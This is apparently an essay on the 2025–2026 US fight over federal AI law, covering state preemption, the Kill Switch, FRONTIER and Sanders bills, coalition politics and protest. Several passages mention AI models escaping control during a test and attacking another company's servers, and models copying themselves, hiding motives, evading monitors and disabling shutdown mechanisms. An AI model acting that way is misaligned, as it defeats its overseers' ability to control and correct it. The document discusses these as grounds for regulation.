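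## The contest over a federal AI law in the United States

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Some federal laws set minimum standards that states may exceed, while others prohibit stricter state laws. Congress can even prohibit stricter state laws without writing any rules of its own, and in 2025 the AI industry's allies asked it to do that.

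Companies wanted preemption because states were writing most of the binding rules on AI, and one large state can in effect set the rules for a product sold nationwide. Lobbying Congress once is also cheaper than lobbying fifty legislatures every year. Risk-focused advocates resisted because state laws were most of what they had won in the United States. Those laws also gave them leverage, because as long as states keep passing them, companies need Congress to preempt them, and legislators can ask for safety rules in return.

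Nuclear power shows how a federal ceiling on state regulation works. Around 1970 Minnesota tried to limit a reactor's radioactive releases more strictly than federal regulators did, and the courts struck down its limits because radiation safety was a federal matter. California later stopped approving new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, arguing that without one they might be a bad investment. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1983 because states could still regulate the economics of nuclear power. A state that cannot regulate a danger directly may therefore obstruct the industry on other grounds, which companies may like even less than direct safety rules.

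### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Republicans had put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterward that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

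A budget bill can contain only budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of funding. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million broadband fund. Cruz compared the plan to a 1998 moratorium on new taxes on internet access. Large technology companies lobbied for the plan, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called a ten-year ban too blunt.

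Opponents of the ban had different reasons. Democrats objected to leaving the industry unregulated, while 17 Republican governors did not want the federal government to override their states. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support a day later and moved to strike the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it before dawn on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

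That margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. After the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the ban's supporters expected to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The senators agreed only that states should not lose their laws without getting something in return. Few of them mentioned extinction, and the vote did not show whether they would support a federal law that set safety rules and barred states from passing stricter ones.

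### Executive Order 14365

In late 2025 Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but they failed again. Leicht concludes from this that a single influential legislator can easily block such an attempt, and that each surprise attempt uses up goodwill.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws. He also asked two other agencies to look for ways to override state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

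An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states too heavily. The trade argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls a court fight over Colorado the test case.

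The order did not stop states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states, including conservative ones, were regulating it more and more six months later. Schneier argues in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order defied voters from California to South Dakota. Illinois passed the first law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing some bills, but that effect is very hard to measure.

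### From a three-year ceiling to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. The ban could have overridden the frontier AI laws of all three states that had them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

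On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The same day Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar).

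| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred: a model resists shutdown, hides from monitors, escapes control, or unintentionally kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage | The commerce secretary finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | None for the ban; the pause on advanced AI lasts until a new agency has rules in place |
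| Power granted | Homeland Security can order a company to restrict or shut down a system | Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use | A new department approves advanced models and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence |
| State laws | Leaves state AI laws in force | Bars new state duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents | The sponsors' summary does not mention them |
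| Largest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison | 20 years in prison, and the "corporate death penalty" |
| Supporters | Members of both parties; Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI | Three sponsors from each party | Progressives; some employees of AI companies |
| Status, early December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Introduced, not passed | Announced, not passed |

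All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### What the Kill Switch Act would cover

The escape of OpenAI's models drew attention to the Kill Switch Act but did not inspire it. The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the escape. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected it with the escape.

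That may also explain why the bill might not count the escape of OpenAI's models as an incident. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models escaped during a test. Officials could argue that an attack on another company's servers was no longer part of the test, but they might have to do so in court. The bill also applies only to companies that make a system available to others, so it might not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

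Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the more basic difficulty of building a mandated kill switch that works. Models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms.

The bill's chief advantage is its narrow scope. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company could appeal an order within 48 hours but would have to obey it while the appeal is pending. Because the bill leaves state AI laws in force, advocates can support it without giving anything up. ControlAI was among the groups that welcomed the bill, according to PrimeTel's *Lawmakers propose federal AI kill switch*.

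### What the FRONTIER Act would give and take

The FRONTIER Act would do more before an emergency. Its duties increase with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit.
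- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the government, that reports at least every six months.

These duties address several of the advocates' complaints about state laws. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured or it happens during a test, so it would probably have covered the OpenAI escape. It also covers models that only the developer's staff use. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, Carson (2026), the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that OpenAI decided how much outside investigators could see of the escape. Carson wants auditors to have a right of access, which the bill would give them.

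The verifiers would have to judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, given the size and probability of each. Experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A developer hiring a verifier would have reason to prefer the more optimistic one, although the government could revoke a verifier's license for poor work.

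In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, then issue a renewable 90-day order. Courts could intervene during the preliminary stage only on constitutional grounds. In return, companies would get a guarantee that no other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers had an obvious reason to want such a clause after the administration used export controls in June to force Anthropic's newest models off the market.

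The restrictions on state laws are narrower than those in the June draft. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could sue companies that broke the federal rules. But the restrictions no longer expire after three years and would last until Congress changed them. The text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" but does not define "new", so courts might have to decide whether it overrides the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois or only later ones.

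The bill would stop states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, while its own reporting duty would cover only models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and states could not require incident reports about them.

Many Democrats reject the bill because of its ceiling. Hashim and Irwin report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee handling the bill, endorsed part of it and said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

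### What the Sanders bill would ban

The Sanders bill includes most of what the strictest risk-focused advocates want. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters at leading companies, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

The definition of superintelligence would cause trouble because it covers systems far less capable than those most people use the word for. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify, in which case the new department would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors may want a low threshold for safety's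 sake, but legislators who mean to ban only future systems might ban current products without realizing it.

Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass. It could still help the other bills by making them look moderate, although opponents can also use it to portray every AI safety bill as a step toward a ban.

### One national standard or fifty

The argument for a single federal standard is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so conflicting laws could force it to build different versions or follow the strictest law everywhere. If that law were California's, voters in Ohio would have no say in it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that can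 test a model for dangers no state could safely examine.

The objection that state laws create a patchwork is stronger against some laws than others. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Two laws conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other, and New York removed much of the difference when it rewrote its frontier law to resemble California's. Companies have a better case against the hundreds of state bills on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI, but the FRONTIER Act would not affect most of those.

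Defenders of state laws often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory by trying out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument because it draws on state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53, and its yearly audits follow Illinois's law.

The argument for letting states serve as laboratories for policy is weaker for the worst dangers. If a model escaped in California, people in every other state would also be at risk, and California has an economic reason to treat its largest companies gently. These concerns favor a strong federal minimum standard, but they do not by themselves favor barring states from setting stricter rules, since those rules would also protect neighboring states. Adam Thierer, an opponent of heavy regulation whom Hashim and Irwin quote, makes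 a practical political case for such a bar, arguing that there will be no national framework unless Democrats accept preemption of state laws on frontier models.

### The argument about China

Supporters of preemption have repeatedly told Congress that state rules would help China overtake the United States. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says the administration used this argument even against basic transparency rules. She considers the argument debunked because California's law has been in force since January and the state is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies.

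Eleven months under California's law, which mostly requires published plans, is good evidence that such rules do little harm, but it does not show what mandatory approval or a long pause would do. The bills also differ greatly in their likely effect on the race. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top group spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even $50 million in verification costs would add only about 1.5%. Delay would matter more. A 45-day suspension could use up a good part of a lead measured in months, and the Sanders pause might last for years while the government set up a department and wrote its rules. Sanders and Casar propose export controls and international agreements to hold back other countries in the meantime, but their bill could not make China agree.

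Some supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that shutdown controls would help developers compete. A statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu predicts that developers who can reliably stop their systems will release them faster and win customers from those who cannot. This is plausible for a bank choosing an AI agent, but a law would hardly be necessary if the market rewarded shutdown controls enough.

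The deeper disagreement is about whether the country that wins the AI race could control what it had built. If it could, American caution might let China take the lead and gain a lasting military advantage. But if the winner could not control the technology, building it first would not make that country safer, and haste by either country would endanger both. A senator therefore cannot settle the argument about China without taking some view on how dangerous AI is.

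### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) forecasts legislation on AI systems and data centers. The morning after the election, Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. Hashim expected the bill to require testing and approval of the most powerful models and to preempt state laws more narrowly.

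One of his reasons was that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and would then need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. He also expected companies to soften their opposition because they would not want to offend the new majority. He thought Trump, who hates losing, might change his advisers and sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, draws a different conclusion from the same election. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he stresses that any bill has to survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation, and he sees an opening for a modest law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the most Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.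 In October, Hashim and Irwin had called winning over Republicans "much easier said than done".

Without Trump's support, Democratic committees can hold hearings, subpoena companies' internal documents and question officials about the safety incidents of 2026. Maria Cantwell, who is due to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. Democrats can also keep preemption out of any bill they dislike. But they need the president's signature to require a safety test, fund a new agency or give an official the power to stop a model. To get it, they could attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that he wants, as Republicans tried to do with preemption.

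In early 2026, Leicht thought Trump would probably sign any AI law a new Congress agreed on, because vetoing a rare consensus would hurt Vice President Vance's chances of succeeding him. He expected the opportunity to end in late 2027, when presidential candidates would start using AI policy to distinguish themselves. That would leave Democrats less than a year to agree among themselves and with some Republicans.

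Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act. She wants evaluators to work inside the largest developers and companies to report near misses as well as incidents. Officials could order specific corrections, or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. These changes would give the government more power than the original bill, and companies will probably ask for a firm ceiling on state laws in return. Restoring the three-year limit from the June draft would be one compromise, since states could act again if the federal rules proved too weak.

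## Forming coalitions with people who have other concerns

Advocates who fear catastrophe are too few to win most legislative votes on their own. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Parents, union members and people who live near new data centers are far more numerous, and many of them also want to restrain AI companies. Risk-focused advocates therefore look for demands that these people can support for their own reasons.

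### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people, such as judges on a panel, agree on a result but disagree about the theory behind it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended such agreements to AI policy researchers, who were arguing about whether to focus on near-term or long-term problems. They think the method suits urgent practical problems where people are unlikely to settle their underlying disagreement soon. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different religious and political traditions adopted in 1948.

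Groups can support the same AI bill even if each thinks the others are worried about the wrong thing. Suppose a bill required outside auditors to test AI models before release and developers to report serious incidents. A child-safety group could support it because an auditor might find that a chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers. A nurses' union could support it because hospitals would learn how often a model gives dangerous advice before managers used it to replace staff. Advocates focused on catastrophic risk would want the auditor to check whether the model hides its abilities or helps people make weapons.

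The three groups' interests conflict once someone has to define which models the bill covers. A high threshold for computing power and revenue, like California's, suits people who fear the most capable models, but it leaves out a small company whose companion app harms children. If the senator lowers the threshold to include that company, thousands of start-ups have a reason to oppose the bill. The union would probably want a clause on layoffs, because a model that passes every safety test may be even better at replacing its members, but that clause could lose the bill Republican votes. The groups could support testing and incident reports together, but they would need separate bills for children's apps and for jobs.

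The twenty organizations that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's September 2026 letter to Senate leaders come close to this imaginary coalition. They include the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, the children's group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers demanded binding standards and independent audits for advanced AI, and mentioned extra rules for children's chatbots only as one of several other measures that deserved attention. The child-safety groups therefore agreed to put their own issue second. No union signed, and the letter does not mention jobs.

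Some partners have gone further and campaigned on frontier AI themselves. The youth group Design It For Us, better known for its work on social media, uses *Tell Congress* to ask supporters to demand auditors inside the leading companies and regulators who can block dangerous models.

Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle, since people who have never discussed their differences don't know which future question will divide them. They also think the worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without producing a policy. The September letter mostly avoids this problem, because a senator can check whether a bill makes audits mandatory and independent.

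### Present harms or catastrophe

For years, risk-focused advocates found it hardest to cooperate with researchers who study the harm AI already does, even though these researchers seemed closest to them. Such researchers have shown, for example, that face-analysis software made more errors with darker-skinned women and that a health care algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra help. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use.

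The dispute grew bitter in 2023, after the letter asking for a pause and the statement on extinction. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The logic is hard to dispute, but it implies that the causes of possible allies can always wait.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint against each field. Critics of safety research say it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them already disadvantaged. Critics of ethics research say that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" often doesn't tell an engineer what to change.

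A related objection is that rich countries are choosing which dangers count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but disputes that it is the most important risk, citing the misinformation that Kenya suffered even before modern chatbots. It also cites a UK House of Lords report that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though the report did not rule out catastrophe.

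AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborate mostly within their own field. Roytburg and Miller analyzed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. More than 85% of the links between the two fields came from 5% of the papers. The fields are less separate than one might conclude from those figures, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had written on both subjects, judging by keywords.

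Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, passing the share on ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They also point out that most developers' safety frameworks set no threshold at which discrimination would require a company to act, with Nvidia and Cohere as partial exceptions.

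Their count partly reflects their method. They assigned each paper to a single field and counted research on discrimination as ethics, so few safety papers were likely to be about race. The number of accepted papers also nearly tripled, so ethics research could have grown even as it lost its lead. Their point about the companies' frameworks is stronger, because those documents determine which findings can delay a product.

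### Does talk of extinction distract people?

If the critics are right about distraction, people who hear about extinction should worry less about problems such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

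One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

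The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it by 0.18 points. The best evidence that they distract people from immediate harms came in May, when participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones throughout.

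The experiment is good evidence that people can worry about one AI danger without worrying less about another, at least for the few minutes it lasted. Years of alarming coverage might have a different effect.

The experiments also can't show what happens to money or legislators' time, which are harder to divide between causes than worry is. A foundation that spends $10 million on preventing loss of control cannot spend the same $10 million on studying biased hiring software, and a Senate committee has limited time for hearings. To measure this kind of distraction, researchers would have to compare grants and hearings before and after 2023 and estimate what would have happened otherwise. Some of the money would probably never have gone to research on discrimination, since several of the largest donors took up AI because they feared catastrophe. Critics have a better example in the EU's code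 of practice, because companies that sign it must always assess loss of control but not discrimination. However, companies were also pressing for a lighter code, so talk of extinction may not be why it treats the two risks differently.

### The partners of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to unite many of these groups behind 33 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), its announcement, presented them as the goals of a new movement that included conservatives and progressives. Endorsers listed on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. PauseAI and ControlAI, which are mainly concerned about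 catastrophe, also endorsed it.

The declaration repeats the institute's 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence, calls for off-switches, and opposes systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. It also includes language about childhood, faith, work and community. Unions were thus willing to endorse a ban on superintelligence in March, though none signed the more specific letter to the Senate in September. They may have disliked that it left out jobs, or perhaps nobody asked them to sign.

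| Partner | What it mainly wants | What it shares with risk-focused advocates | Where they may split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that don't harm children, and companies that pay when they do | Outside testing, incident reports, liability | A law on children's chatbots might satisfy them |
| Unions | Jobs, and a say in how employers use AI | Human control of important decisions | Safe AI can still replace workers; construction unions gain work from data centers |
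| Religious groups | Protection of human dignity, family and faith | Opposition to a race for superintelligence | Some would object even to a superintelligence that scientists had shown to be safe |
| Opponents of data centers | Lower power bills, and less use of local land and water | Slower growth in computing power | Building the data center elsewhere solves their problem |
| Left-wing populists | Less power for billionaires | Strong regulators, and for some a pause | Their economic demands put off Republicans |
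| Right-wing populists | Less power for technology companies, and no help for China | Limits on AI companies | They distrust a treaty with China |

On September 15, 2026, the institute brought many of these people to a hotel in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The audience and speakers included clergy, film actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other.

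Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of "oligarchs" but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" every part of the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before dealing with regulation at home. They might still agree on part of a policy, since the bill Sanders announced soon afterward includes export controls. But a treaty would require years of talks and inspections involving a government that Bannon wants to cut off from the AI industry.

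The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The assembly did not produce a common plan. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) found that the House members who opened the assembly disagreed about how to regulate AI. Janssen also doubted that the shared anger would easily turn into action.

Left and right can more easily join in asking for information. A week before the assembly, more than two dozen organizations from both sides urged the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). No signer had to give up anything to support that, and each could judge the framework after reading it.

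### How AI becomes a party issue

A policy that both parties support is less vulnerable to a change of power at the next election. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how AI policy gains and loses such support in state legislatures. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 replied. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

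Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed more about remedies. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred something lighter. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's expertise in AI. Only about 2% of legislators replied, and roughly 43 of those who did were Democrats, so the smaller differences between the parties mean little.

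Four case studies of state laws help to explain the pattern:

- In 2019 an Idaho bill would have required proof that software used in decisions about releasing defendants before trial was free of bias. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement after opponents disputed that there was any bias, and kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The legislature passed it unanimously. The bail industry, which the software threatened, had lobbied for the bill.
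- Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI analyzes their video interviews. In 2021 some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.
- Colorado passed a 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote.
- A year later, Colorado's restrictions on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics had supported the bill, and it covered schools as well as police, so the debate was not only about crime.

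Jacobson and colleagues call the last tactic "subsystem shopping", which means presenting a new issue as part of whichever policy area has the most favorable politics. Loss of control over AI suits this tactic because it is a new problem on which neither party has a traditional position. The usual remedies suit it less well, since a federal agency that licenses AI models, for example, would revive an old argument about the size of government.

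Jacobson and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may vote for a light rule to avoid a heavier one, while Democrats vote for it as a first step. A transparency law can pass easily this way, and the parties then discover their disagreement when someone proposes audits. The survey predates ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for agreement has since narrowed as companies have learned to lobby together.

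By 2026 advocates were often addressing the two parties separately. In July the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). In October progressive groups warned candidates to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Separate campaigns let each audience hear reasons it already finds persuasive, but conservatives may see the progressives' threats and conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

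### What happened to environmentalism

American environmentalists once had strong support in both parties. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* links this support to the movement's early attention to local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles, a river fire in Cleveland and planned dams in the Grand Canyon. The national parties had no settled position on a particular dam, so people who voted differently could oppose it together.

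In the late 1980s much of the environmental movement turned to climate change, a global problem. Its leaders worked closely with Al Gore, a rising Democrat, and did too little to find Republican allies. They also suffered two damaging defeats. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, with exemptions for favored industries, but the tax failed in the Senate. In 1997 the administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, although the Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against joining a treaty on such terms. Environmental groups also took liberal positions on unrelated subjects and reliably endorsed Democrats.

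AI Impacts thinks activists could have kept climate change bipartisan, as it is in some European countries, by making different choices, though it puts more of the blame on fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks. A single case can't show how much the activists' choices mattered. The US parties were moving apart on many subjects, and oil companies had reason to fight climate policy no matter how it was presented. The advice to avoid unrelated causes seems the safest, because a voter who wants cleaner air but opposes abortion has a reason to leave an environmental group that campaigns for abortion rights.

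Opposition to data centers, which won nearly every local ballot measure on the subject in November 2026, is AI's closest equivalent to the early campaigns against smog and dams. It attracts people from both parties and has visible local causes. But unlike cutting smog in Los Angeles, which gave residents the cleaner air they wanted, blocking a data center does little by itself about the danger that risk-focused advocates fear, because the company may train the same model in another state. Local campaigns still protect a town's quiet and water, and they can help those advocates meet Republicans.

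### Traded away or taken over

The writer Anton Leicht fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause", a movement that takes up every issue and loses its focus on existential risk. Alex McCoy, who works with left-wing groups for the campaign Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws anyway and that organized groups will shape them. He argues that if risk-focused advocates stay out of ordinary politics, legislators will leave out their concerns. McCoy is probably right about getting a bill onto the agenda, but Leicht's worry becomes more pressing later, when negotiators decide which clauses to give up.

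Opponents can satisfy a coalition's members one at a time. In 2025, exceptions covering children and musicians, but not frontier AI, briefly won Senator Blackburn's support for a ban on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 similarly leaves room for state laws on children but not for new ones on catastrophic risk. A child-safety group could accept that without losing much. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies nevertheless told the Senate in September that states should stay free to go further, which suggests that the coalition is still intact. But the two groups have not yet had to choose between that position and a strong federal law on children's chatbots.

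A partner's cause can also draw attention away from the danger that brought risk-focused advocates into the coalition. At the time of the Pro-Human Assembly, Speaker Mike Johnson was arguing that companies, not Congress, should police AI safety. House leaders had scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. Politicians could respond to public anger about AI by supporting that bill, without regulating any AI models.

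The same thing can happen in a coalition's own campaigns. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page from a group that campaigns against corporate power, opens with billionaires who treat the world as a laboratory, then turns to energy bills, health care costs and propaganda. It mentions that AI could "wipe us out" but does not mention superintelligence. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces the clause that would prohibit superintelligence, but the short statement it asks visitors to support mentions only dignity, creativity, work, relationships and holding companies accountable. Legislators will not know from the number of signatures how many signers want the ban.

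Advocates can test a proposed compromise by asking whether, if it had been law in July 2026, it would have required anyone to prevent, report or investigate the escape of OpenAI's models. A cap on electricity prices would fail this test, as would most rules on children's chatbots. A coalition can also protect itself by campaigning for one demand, as the nuclear freeze movement did in the 1980s, or by having each partner promise to reject any deal that drops another's essential clause. Under such a promise, risk-focused advocates would have to oppose a strong frontier AI law if it left out the essential clause of the unions or the parents, and those who expect disaster within a few years might not keep their word.

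## Mass campaigns and protest

AI protesters have begun to borrow the language of the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which persuaded millions of Americans to vote for a single demand aimed at preventing a nuclear war. AI protests still draw far fewer people.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, took a short proposal to the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a pacifist and environmentalist group. According to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*, the proposal asked the United States and the Soviet Union for an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Most arms-control proposals were hard to follow without some knowledge of warheads and treaties, but anyone could understand the idea of both countries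 stopping together, as Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) points out. Opponents objected that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead in medium-range missiles in Europe and leave Moscow with no reason to bargain them away.

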